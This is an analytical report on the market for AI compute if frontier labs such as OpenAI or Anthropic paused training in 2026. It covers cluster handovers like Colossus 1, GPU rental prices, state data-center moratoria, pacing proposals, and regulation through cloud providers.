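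Amazon had installed about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Anthropic said in April that it was using more than a million of them. That leaves fewer than 400,000 chips, or about 260,000 H100e, for Amazon's own AI researchers and all its other customers. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 imply that Anthropic had a slightly smaller share, which would leave up to about 390,000 H100e. On either estimate, if Amazon took back the machines Anthropic uses for research, it could roughly double the Trainium2 capacity available to its own researchers, or more than double it if other customers were using much of the remainder. The researchers' total compute would grow by a smaller proportion if they already had a lot of Nvidia chips.

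The estimate for Microsoft assumes the company supplied between half and all of the 1.5 million H100e that OpenAI used outside Abilene, and that OpenAI used half of that supply for research. If Microsoft's own AI team had started with as much compute as SpaceX's, about 0.6 million H100e, getting the research machines back would have increased its compute by roughly 60 to 120%. The true increase could be well outside that range, because Microsoft hasn't disclosed how much compute its team has.

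DeepMind would gain the least in proportion. It already had about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Google was free to give it more. A quarter more compute would still be useful, but DeepMind didn't need Anthropic's machines to attempt a run of Astra's size.

SpaceX was planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e, and getting Colossus 1 back would add only about a fifth to that. The returned machines could matter more to SpaceX's own lab than that suggests, because Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2. But keeping them for the lab would mean giving up rent. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If another customer would pay anything close to that, SpaceX would need a very good reason to use the machines itself.

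## Whether other customers would take the capacity

Large AI companies have given up data center capacity several times since 2024, and another large AI company has usually taken it within weeks. But most of that capacity was at sites that had no chips yet. Colossus 1, which SpaceX rented to Anthropic in May 2026, is the only large working cluster known to have gone from one frontier developer to another, and Anthropic wanted it for serving customers. None of these companies was pausing its training. The cases are therefore good evidence of how much demand there is and how quickly capacity can change hands, but weaker evidence of what a paused lab would agree to.

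### Capacity that has changed hands

| Capacity | Who gave it up | Who took it | How long it took | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first phase | xAI, mid-2024 | OpenAI, through Oracle | No gap | A site where construction was just starting |
| Abilene expansion, 672 MW | OpenAI and Oracle, March 2026 | Microsoft | Three weeks from the first report | Plans, and land that Crusoe was still clearing |
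| Narvik, Norway | OpenAI, 2026 | Microsoft, which will rent computing power there to OpenAI | Unknown | A lease |
| Stargate UK | OpenAI, 2026 | No known taker; reportedly paused | Not applicable | Nothing |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX, May 2026 | Anthropic | About a month | Over 220,000 working chips |
| Older Nvidia chips rented from Oracle | Microsoft, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Working chips, number unknown |

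Abilene's first phase was originally meant for xAI (now SpaceXAI). Siegler's *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'* quotes The Information's account that Elon Musk discussed a site there with Oracle and the developer Crusoe, then suddenly decided to build his own data center. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI drops plans for 10bn Oracle cloud expansion* says the talks broke down because xAI's schedule was demanding and Oracle doubted the power supply at xAI's preferred location.

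Oracle had its next customer before the end of its talks with xAI became public. On June 11, 2024, Oracle (2024) announced that it would provide extra capacity for OpenAI through Microsoft's cloud. Four weeks later, Reuters' *Musk's xAI, Oracle end talks on $10 billion server deal* (2024) cited a source who said another customer had already signed for the capacity xAI had been negotiating for. Oracle's announcement doesn't mention Abilene, but The Information says Oracle began working with Crusoe on the site for OpenAI that same month, so it was very likely the same capacity.

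xAI gave up only the planned capacity. It was already renting about 16,000 Nvidia GPUs from Oracle and remained a customer at least through 2024. OpenAI, meanwhile, had to wait for Crusoe to put up the first two buildings, which took just under a year. A competitor that takes over a site at this stage is still about a year away from training anything on it.

In **the Abilene expansion**, by contrast, OpenAI was the company that walked away. OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe had been discussing since mid-2025 whether to enlarge the campus from 1.2 to about 2 GW. A Bloomberg report reprinted in Insurance Journal (2026) attributes the collapse of the talks to financing problems and OpenAI's frequent changes to its demand forecasts. Tom's Hardware relays a different explanation from The Information: power for the new buildings was about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling a newer generation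 of chips. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said the company had chosen to put the extra capacity in other locations. OpenAI was still expanding, so it had changed sites rather than cut its demand.

Crusoe had at least two interested customers within weeks. Nvidia reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped attract Meta as a potential tenant, because it wanted to keep AMD's chips out of the buildings. Meta was still negotiating when Bloomberg published its story on March 6, but Microsoft got the site. Crusoe (2026) announced the project on March 27.

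Press reports give the size of the Abilene expansion as 600, 700 or 900 MW. Crusoe's own figures are two buildings with 336 MW of computing equipment each, or 672 MW in all, and a 900 MW power plant. The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind* wrongly describes the data center as already built, when Crusoe was still clearing the land. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) forecasts that the two buildings will open in September and November 2027 with Nvidia Rubin chips equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. Microsoft would then have nearly as much compute from this site as OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025, after a wait of a year and a half.

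In June, Meta instead agreed to take 1.6 GW from Crusoe at sites in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe обеспечит Meta 1,6 ГВт новых мощностей ЦОД* (2026).

**Some projects stop instead.** OpenAI's British Stargate project is reportedly only paused. In June 2026, Crusoe stopped work on a 1.8 GW campus in Cheyenne, Wyoming. Crusoe said its customer had asked for the pause, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), but Collins's *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan* (2026) reports that Crusoe had failed to win customers, including Google. On either account, Crusoe had no other customer ready to take the site, despite having contracts for 4.9 GW elsewhere.

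The closest precedent for a lab moving its demand away from its compute provider is Microsoft's experience with OpenAI. Microsoft had planned a huge expansion around OpenAI's growth, and then OpenAI moved much of its training to Oracle and Crusoe. The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Microsoft froze 1.5 GW of its own construction due in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft chose to wait rather than finish the buildings and look for other customers. By January 2026 it had too few GPUs for its cloud customers, so waiting may have lost it some sales.

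A pause would probably have the same effect on sites that are still under construction. If the developer has another customer ready, that customer takes over the site quickly. Otherwise, it's cheaper for the developer to stop building than to finish the site and hope to find a customer.

### How SpaceX came to rent out Colossus 1

Musk built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis after he turned down Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that it has 276,000 H100e and cost $12.9 billion. The Information reported that by spring 2026 xAI had more servers than it could keep busy, while OpenAI and Anthropic had almost no spare capacity. SpaceX, which had bought xAI and was preparing to go public, was bearing the cost. Its AI business lost more than $6 billion in 2025, four times its 2024 loss, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

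SpaceX had already rented some servers to Cursor, a coding assistant it was buying, when it agreed on May 6 to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. SpaceX's own lab lost little, because it was training its next model, Grok 5, at the newer Colossus 2 (SpaceX prospectus, quoted in Willison, 2026). In the prospectus, SpaceX describes the arrangement as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity" while keeping the option to take it back.

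Anthropic was short of capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, compared with the ten times the company had planned for, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Customers were running into usage limits. In an announcement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*, Anthropic promised that the new machines would directly help Claude's paying subscribers. Its compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote that they would be used for inference.

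The handover was fast. Anthropic expected to have the whole site within the month, and Epoch AI assumes, based on the announcement rather than any observation, that Anthropic was using the machines by June 1. According to SpaceX's filing, capacity builds up through May and June at a reduced fee, so the full transfer, including some machines at Colossus 2, may have taken closer to two months.

The price also shows how badly Anthropic needed the machines. At $1.25 billion a month, its payments would take a little over ten months to equal the estimated cost of building Colossus 1, though they also cover part of Colossus 2. Anthropic accepted this price even though SpaceX could take the machines back at short notice. A paused lab that wanted to let others use its machines temporarily might therefore find a customer without offering a long lease.

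But Colossus 1 is a favorable case. SpaceX owned the chips and wanted to rent them out, so nobody had to persuade a tenant to leave. The site also had Nvidia chips, which Anthropic already used elsewhere. OpenAI and Oracle would have to agree before anyone else could take over the capacity at Abilene, and Trainium or TPU capacity would have far fewer possible takers.

### Rental prices in 2026

Rental prices suggest that most Nvidia machines would have found a new customer in autumn 2026. Epoch AI estimated that by May the price of a GPU-hour (one chip rented for one hour) had risen about 30% since the start of the year. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) uses figures from Silicon Data, a firm that tracks these prices. In those figures, the hourly price of an H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, and the price of the newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50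 and $5.80.

Prices were still rising in October. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a comparison based on another price index, Ornn Data, but two news reports give different numbers from it:

| Nvidia chip | Rise since January, per Asianet Newsable | Rise since January, per ixbt.com |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | About 65% | 73% |
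| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | Some increase | 9% |

Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* may explain the difference. It says Andreessen Horowitz also compared prices with what they would have been if the chips had lost value steadily over six years, and found them 9% to 143% higher. Those are the lowest and highest figures in ixbt.com's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which probably mixes up the two comparisons. On either set of numbers, even a six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January.

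Neither article gives prices in dollars. If the H100 started the year at just under $2 an hour, a rise of 35% to 54% would put it at roughly $2.70 to $3.10, which fits Silicon Data's August figure. The same calculation for the B200 gives more than $10, nearly double its August price. Ornn Data probably started from a lower price in January, so the H100 estimate is more reliable.

Prices can change quickly. In the same index, H100 and B200 prices fell during the first quarter to about 23% below their January level, then recovered in April and May. This is hard to reconcile with the 30% rise by May that Epoch AI reports, though the two sources may cover different kinds of contract. An owner that had to find a new customer in March would have been in a much worse position than one that did so in October.

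Short leases have also become more expensive than long ones, at least in China. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) lists a machine with eight H100s at 87,000 yuan a month for one year, compared with 75,000 to 76,000 yuan in August for four- to five-year contracts. These are asking prices in a market affected by US export controls, so they are weak evidence of American rents. But Anthropic also reports paying significantly more for short-term capacity, which would help a lab that wanted to give up its machines for only a year.

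Oracle's own figures also suggest strong demand. It claims 97.9% utilization and says it is renewing GPU contracts at prices 20% above the original ones. At that utilization rate, a campus the size of Abilene, with about a million H100e, would have only about 21,000 spare. Oracle needs investors to believe in this demand, but the outside price data make the 20% premium plausible.

### Older chips and the risk of a glut

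Not every customer renews. On November 6, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was ending a deal to rent AI computing from Oracle. The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* carries Reuters' account of the story, which relies on unnamed sources. Microsoft had reportedly declined to renew the contract and had been switching off the rented machines for some months, because they used an older generation of Nvidia chips and no longer met its needs.

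The deal dates from 2023, when Microsoft needed extra servers for the AI version of its Bing search engine. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Microsoft* (2026), a fuller account from a Greek business newspaper, adds that Bloomberg could not establish the deal's size. Oracle responded that demand remained strong, including for earlier generations of GPUs. It may well have already rented the machines to someone else, possibly at a higher price, but it didn't say so.

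The report shows that one very large customer no longer wanted these chips, but not whether anyone else did. Microsoft has committed more than $80 billion to renting from other cloud companies, and some of its executives have also complained about those companies' costs and delays. One of the companies, IREN, had to postpone some deliveries from the end of the year to January or late February after Microsoft asked for changes to the network design. If a new tenant at a paused lab's cluster wanted similar changes, the handover would take longer than it did at Colossus 1.

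The age of the chips probably matters less for a pause in late 2026 than it did for Microsoft. Abilene has GB200s, which are two or three years newer than most of the chips Oracle could have installed for Bing. Age would matter more in a pause that began in 2028, when Rubin chips will be common and the early buildings at Abilene will hold an older generation.

The bigger risk is that the shortage ends. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he expects too much computing capacity and falling prices by 2027 or 2028, and that he looks forward to renting cheaply then. Microsoft would benefit from lower rents, so he isn't neutral, but it also owns many chips that would lose value, which makes his prediction harder to dismiss.

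Investors have similar doubts about companies whose main business is renting out chips. In late October, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius were among the hardest hit in a selloff of AI stocks, even as rental prices rose. Investors worried that data center operators with heavy debts wouldn't earn enough to justify what they had spent. If rental prices fell, Microsoft or Google could use spare chips for their own products. CoreWeave has no such products, so it would have to accept almost any rent that covered its running costs and helped with its loan payments. Lower rents would be bad for CoreWeave's lenders but would make it easier for a smaller AI developer to get chips.

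### Who would be the next tenant

**The other leading lab** would be the most obvious customer for the capacity. If OpenAI had stopped all research at the end of 2025 and released the 0.87 million H100e it was using for that, Anthropic would have needed to grow its compute by about 73% to take everything. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would have absorbed the machines in roughly five months. If Anthropic had stopped instead, OpenAI could have absorbed the 0.6 to 0.7 million H100e in less than three months of its usual growth, provided it could run its software on all of Anthropic's chips.

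Money could be a tighter limit. At $2 to $3 per H100e-hour, 0.87 million H100e would cost Anthropic $15 billion to $23 billion a year, on top of the $70.7 billion it has already committed to pay in the year to September 2027. Anthropic would probably want only some of the machines. Even if it used them only for inference, as it said it would at Colossus 1, it could then use more of its other clusters for research.

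**Meta** is the other buyer with enough money to take a whole campus. Before its talks over Abilene, it had signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and it planned to spend as much as $135 billion on capital projects in 2026. Meta also has a lab that trains frontier models. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest only about half of Meta's AI compute went to that lab, while Meta used the rest to choose which posts and ads to show Facebook and Instagram users. The lab's share has probably risen since, because Meta began prioritizing it late that year.

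Google and Microsoft also rent capacity from others and have frontier teams, but both would have customers waiting for the same machines. SpaceX is an unlikely tenant because it has been renting out capacity to Anthropic and Google.

**Smaller developers** could rarely afford a cluster big enough for frontier training. A hundred thousand B200s, roughly the number of chips in Astra's training run, would cost about $5 billion a year at August prices. A thousand would cost about $50 million, which a well-funded startup can pay. The owner could rent the cluster to a hundred such companies, which together might use every chip. None of them could train a model on Astra's scale, though some could improve existing open models or train smaller ones.

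**Ordinary businesses** would mostly use the machines to run existing models. A bank that rents a few hundred GPUs, for example, has no interest in training a frontier model. This group is large. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Likely users of the rest include companies that run open models, generate images and video, recommend products, or work on biology and robotics.

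How an owner rents out a cluster matters at least as much as whether it finds customers. If one frontier lab rents the whole cluster, it can still be used to train a flagship model. If the owner divides it among many customers on separate contracts, the owner might have to wait for the longest contract to end before the whole cluster is available again.

### One lab pausing, or both

If only one lab paused, rental prices would probably stay high. Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes of the tight supply in 2026, and one of them would still be buying. The remaining lab would also gain some of the paused lab's customers, giving it another reason to want the machines. An owner with a large Nvidia cluster to rent out would be more likely to rent it to the paused lab's direct competitor in this situation than in any other.

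If both labs paused, the market would lose its two fastest-growing buyers at once. Halting all research at both labs at the end of 2025 would have released about 1.5 million H100e. That isn't an overwhelming amount for the world to absorb, because its working AI compute was then between 12 and 16 million H100e and roughly tripling each year, adding 1.5 million H100e every four to six weeks.

The labs' lost growth would be harder to replace. OpenAI went from about 0.4 million to 1.74 million H100e during 2025. If the world total tripled that year to the estimated 16 million, it grew by nearly 11 million, and OpenAI alone took about an eighth of that. Both labs have since signed contracts for many times what they were using then. In a joint pause, suppliers would need new customers for the machines the labs released and for much of the capacity the suppliers were about to install.

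Prices would have to fall for other customers to take all this capacity. They fell 23% in the first quarter of 2026 without any pause, so a joint pause of several months could easily cause a larger drop. Lower prices would bring in businesses and smaller developers that the shortage had kept out, and a larger share of the machines would go to uses other than frontier training.

Meta and Google would be the main exceptions. Meta's lab had about a million H100e at the end of 2025, so even a third of what OpenAI and Anthropic released would have increased its compute by half. Meta could also have rented that capacity more cheaply without them bidding against it. A joint pause would remove the two most likely takers, but it would make the machines cheaper for any frontier developer outside it.

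## When the machines would stand idle

At late-2026 prices, a working cluster would rarely sit idle for lack of a customer. An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, so at an assumed ten cents a kilowatt-hour its electricity costs around 15 cents an hour, while the chip rents for nearly $3. The rent would have to fall by about 95% before it no longer covered electricity, and by somewhat less before it no longer covered cooling, repairs and staff as well. If a cluster sits idle during a pause, it is most likely because the lab is holding on to it or a rule keeps other users out.

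### A lab that wants its cluster back

In a short pause, the lab keeps paying for its reserved machines, and nobody else has the right to use them. Lending them out would also be slow. SpaceX needed one to two months to transfer Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so handing over a cluster and getting it back might take two to four months, plus the time the borrower spent using it. That makes lending pointless in a pause of a few weeks and hard to justify in one much shorter than half a year. This threshold is inferred from one case, and two labs that used the same chips and similar software might transfer a cluster faster.

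Even then, some of the cluster would stay in use. During OpenAI's 2026 pauses, only the machines not needed for permitted research and tests could have been idle, and how many there were isn't public.

### An order that binds the machines

A government that wants to stop training can restrict the lab or the hardware. If it ordered only OpenAI to stop, and OpenAI gave up Abilene, Oracle could rent the chips there to another developer. If it banned frontier training on those chips by any tenant, a new tenant could still use them for inference or smaller jobs. The machines would stand idle only if the government ordered them switched off, or if too few customers wanted them for the permitted uses.

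Switching the machines off wastes more than banning only training, but it is much easier to check. An inspector can tell from a site's power consumption whether a large cluster is running. Telling training from inference is harder, because reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference. A government that doubted it could tell them apart might therefore order the machines switched off.

If an order stopped CoreWeave from providing the machines, CoreWeave could bear the loss, because the contract clause that covers power failures would probably let OpenAI stop paying and cancel after 30 days. Owners would have a strong reason to oppose such an order or ask for compensation. The CoreWeave clause is untested in this situation, and other contracts may divide the loss differently.

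### Whether the 2026 agreements reach the owners

Owners could also agree to leave freed machines switched off, or to keep them away from frontier developers. The main pacing proposals and agreements of 2026 don't appear to call for either.

The first was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on July 28. In it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The full text, in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, requests "technical and governance tools" and an international effort to develop them. These could include limits on compute, but the letter doesn't name specific tools. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

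Almost all the signatures came from four companies. A copy of the list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 names, of which 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 included at least one each from Microsoft and Amazon, so Oracle and CoreWeave had at most 16 between them. Such a low count isn't surprising, because the letter was for employees of frontier AI companies. thezvi considers SpaceX the only conspicuous absence. An employee's signature doesn't commit the employer to do anything with its data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, but they own almost none of the machines they use.

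Dario Amodei's plan is aimed at AI companies too. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

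None of the steps Amodei lists restricts who may rent a cluster. He also writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so a company that followed the plan might free few machines, and it could use those for longer testing and more alignment work. The plan does affect hardware in one respect, because Amodei supports restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those restrictions would not change who could take over a cluster in Texas or Indiana.

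Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), moved from voluntary steps to legislation. It lists five principles, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. None of the five, as listed, mentions cloud companies or data centers. Such a law could still affect the owners of the machines indirectly, because a speed limit would apply to a developer no matter whose machines it used. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he isn't proposing to leave clusters idle.

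The White House accord of September 29 has more powerful signatories, but it has no legal force and none of its promises limits re-letting. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It applies to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026). Companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge.

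Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

| Cluster owner | Signed the accord? | Has its own AI lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes |
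| SpaceX | Yes, through xAI | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Yes |
| Oracle | No | No frontier lab |
| CoreWeave | No | No frontier lab |

Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and only two of them, Google and Meta, signed. Nvidia also signed, but its signature adds little because it mainly sells chips. However, its guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus would give it a say in choosing the next tenant if OpenAI defaulted.

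Oracle's absence from a future agreement would matter less if the agreement stopped every frontier developer from training. Oracle could rent Abilene to anyone, but the new tenant still couldn't use it for a frontier run. The owners' cooperation becomes important when a capable developer stays outside the agreement, because an owner could refuse to rent that developer a large cluster. The absence of Microsoft or Amazon would be more serious, because each both rents out compute and develops models, and could use machines its tenants gave back for its own models.

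An agreement among owners might also be illegal. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter mentioned antitrust problems. If several cloud companies agreed to keep chips off the market, rents would probably rise, the kind of result competition law is meant to prevent. A common safety standard would be easier to defend. An agreement that left machines idle would therefore probably need government support.

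### Regulation through cloud companies

A government could instead make cloud companies responsible for what happens on their machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues in detail that compute providers should secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers are doing and help enforce the rules. In a pause, a provider might check whether a customer was running a banned training job and cut off access if it was. This approach is appealing because a few companies run most of the large clusters and already measure how much computing their customers buy.

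In January 2024 the US Commerce Department had made a much narrower proposal. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. It wouldn't have restricted re-letting a cluster from one American lab to another.

Several objections apply to the larger idea:

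- **Visibility.** A provider can see how many chips are busy and how much data moves between them. It may not be able to distinguish a banned run from permitted work without a closer look at the customer's software.
- **Confidentiality.** Closer inspection would expose a lab's methods to companies that compete with it. Anthropic already warns investors that its suppliers might learn about its business just from the capacity it orders.
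- **Evasion.** A developer could divide its work among several providers or move it abroad. Splitting a large run would slow it down, but smaller experiments are easy to divide.
- **In-house training.** Google, Meta and SpaceX train on their own machines. A rule that applied only to services for outside customers would miss them, and it could even favor an owner's lab over the tenants it was policing.

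Existing contracts are another obstacle. CoreWeave gave up the right to end OpenAI's agreement over unlawful use, so a law would have to override that term before CoreWeave could do much to enforce a pause. Even if a pause on training were well enforced, customers could still rent the machines to run existing models. Regulation through cloud providers would therefore do more to stop competitors from training on freed capacity than to leave it idle.

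### Old chips and unfinished sites

Age alone is a poor reason to leave a chip unused while rents are this high. Microsoft has been switching off older chips it rented from Oracle, but Oracle may have found another customer for them. Old chips are more likely to go unused when power is scarce. A GB200 does about 75% more computing per kilowatt than an H100, so an owner that can't get more power has a good reason to replace its older machines with new ones. The old chips might then sit in storage while the site kept running.

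Unfinished sites are different, because there may be no chips to re-let. Three kinds of unused capacity are easy to confuse:

| Kind of capacity | What exists | What a competitor could get |
|---|---|---|
| Freed | Working chips whose user has left | A cluster, within days to a few months |
| Waiting | Chips without a powered building, or a building without chips | Parts of a cluster, but nothing to train on yet |
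| Never built | Contracts, permits or bare land | A chance to build there later |

A building with power but no chips typically costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, according to Cleanview, or about a quarter of the price of a complete AI data center. If a lab canceled a site at that stage, the building could stand empty, but the rest of the money might never be spent there. Chips the lab hadn't yet accepted could go to another buyer, and a competitor with a finished building could use them to gain computing power without taking over the site. The 2026 pauses ended too soon to affect most deliveries, so they didn't test this.

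Investors worry that chips will arrive before their buildings are ready. Freedom Bunker relays a Goldman Sachs analysis from November that found enough construction under way through 2027 for most of the expected additions and described timing as the main risk. But the article itself warns that if a project slips by two years, the owner of the chips ordered for it could be installing hardware that is two years out of date.

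### State limits on new data centers

The state limits of 2026 mostly affect capacity that doesn't exist yet. New York was first. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a temporary halt to new data centers that need more than 50 MW while officials studied their effects on the grid and the environment, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Texas paused grid approvals in August and state permits in September.

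The November elections made further limits likely. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or already imposed a pause. They hold 158.6 GW of planned capacity, of which Texas alone has 88.4 GW. The promises vary:

- In Texas, Gina Hinojosa wants a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections.
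- In Ohio, Amy Acton supports a moratorium until data centers use union labor, pay their full utility costs and bring their own energy.
- In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms wants a pause on all new construction.
- In New Mexico, Deb Haaland has promised a moratorium on large data centers from her first day in office.

Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts a much smaller effect. Texas resumed permit reviews on November 17, though its grid operator had not yet resumed approvals for large new connections. Hinojosa has pledged a new pause from January 19. If it lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027, Rystad Energy expects it to delay about 3 GW, or 2.5% of the 121 GW the firm expects the United States to add from 2027 to 2030. The delay would be about 1 GW nationwide without a new Texas pause, and more than 10 GW if the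 pauses lasted another year.

These figures are compatible with Thomas's. He counts everything planned in the affected states, while Rystad Energy estimates how much would arrive late, leaving out projects it never expected to open. Only 16% of the capacity it expects still needs approval, and about half of what developers plan for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof. Ordinary construction delays will push back nearly a third of the capacity it expects in those two years. Rystad Energy's estimate is the better guide to how many chips will be running, although it depends on what governors do once they take office.

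The cost of reserving power may have a more lasting effect. From January, Virginia will require data centers that sign new power contracts to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $750 million for a 500 MW site. A lab that thought it might have to pause would find such a commitment harder to justify.

OpenAI looks especially exposed to a pause. All of its planned capacity is in states whose new governors have backed one, according to a Cleanview chart described by Freedom Bunker. The near-term risk is smaller than the chart suggests, because Abilene is nearly complete and Shackelford County was due to receive its first racks in November. The Ohio campus and the New Mexico site are at greater risk because they still need permits.

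None of these state limits would free a working chip, and Thomas notes that the 56.7 GW already under construction nationwide is less exposed to them. By slowing the opening of new sites, the limits could make working clusters scarcer. A cluster that a paused lab gave up would then be easier to rent out, so the limits make it slightly less likely that working machines would stand idle.

### What Oracle's force majeure notice changes

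Oracle may have to pay if the New Mexico site, known as Project Jupiter, is late. In September, Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the Blue Owl subsidiary developing the site, citing possible delays in getting power. According to a source in Reuters' *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data center project over power delays*, the contract makes Oracle responsible for the power and doesn't let it terminate the lease under any circumstances.

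The notice instead lets Oracle pay a lower rent for longer. Blue Owl earns 9% a year on about $3 billion of equity while the site is under development and around 11% after completion, a difference of roughly $60 million a year. Oracle also covers the cost of the debt. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Freedom Bunker, if the site wasn't ready, Oracle would owe a "carry cost" for up to three years, covering the interest and a set return for Blue Owl.

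Oracle insisted the project was on schedule and called such notices common. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that Oracle also denied it was leaving. The denial fits the reported terms, since the notice postpones the full rent but doesn't cancel it. The claim about the schedule is less reassuring, because the notice protects Oracle if the site misses its 2028 opening. Lenders seem to have doubts too, since the site's $18 billion of construction loans were trading at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar by October. Haaland, who wrote that the site's gas plants would not exist under her, has since won the governorship.

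If Project Jupiter never opened, Oracle could owe money for years on a site with nothing there to lease to anyone else. The notice was about power, so the case doesn't show that a training pause would count as force majeure. But Blue Owl's investors wouldn't accept even the risk that power would arrive late, so they would probably resist the risk that a tenant's customer would choose to stop training.

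### One cluster under three pauses

Suppose a lab rents 500 MW of GB200 chips at a single site from a company with no frontier lab. The cluster is equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, more than twice what OpenAI used to train Astra. The contract runs for several more years, and the lab can't end it early. At the rate OpenAI pays, the cluster costs about $6.5 billion a year.

| | Two weeks, voluntary | One year, one lab | One year, all developers |
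|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the machines | The lab | The lab, unless it arranges a release | The lab, in most cases |
| Who pays | The lab, about $250 million | The lab, then any new tenant | The lab, or the owner if an order shuts the site |
| What runs | Permitted research and tests, with some chips idle | Mostly customer service, possibly a rival's training later | Customer service and smaller jobs, or nothing after a shutdown order |
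| What is inference | How many chips sit idle | Nearly everything after the lab keeps the cluster | Nearly everything |

The two-week pause is closest to what has already happened. OpenAI's behavior in 2026 and its CoreWeave contract support the first two rows. The share of idle chips is unknown. If a third were idle, the lab would pay a little over $80 million for unused machines and would have the whole cluster ready for the restart.

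In a **one-year pause by one lab**, the lab would probably start by using the cluster to serve customers. This is inferred, but both labs have uses for the extra capacity. As its suppliers delivered more machines, the lab would look for capacity to give up. It would most likely start with whatever it could leave at short notice and keep this cluster, which it has to pay for anyway.

A competitor could change that by offering more. If it paid 20% above the current price, the owner would earn an extra $1.3 billion a year and could use part of that to persuade the lab to leave. The cluster might then be idle for a month or two during the handover before the competitor began a large run. Oracle says it gets that 20% premium on renewed GPU contracts, but no lab is known to have made such a deal for a cluster it was using.

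In a **one-year pause that bound all developers**, no competitor could legally use the cluster for a frontier run. Several labs would have spare machines at once, so rents would probably fall. If rents halved, a new tenant would pay only $3.25 billion a year, and the owner would have little reason to release the lab from its contract at $6.5 billion a year. The lab would keep the cluster and use it to serve more customers, perhaps at lower prices, and some chips could sit idle if demand grew too slowly. If a government also ordered the machines switched off, all 600,000 H100e would stand idle, and the owner could lose the $6.5 billion a year under terms like CoreWeave's.
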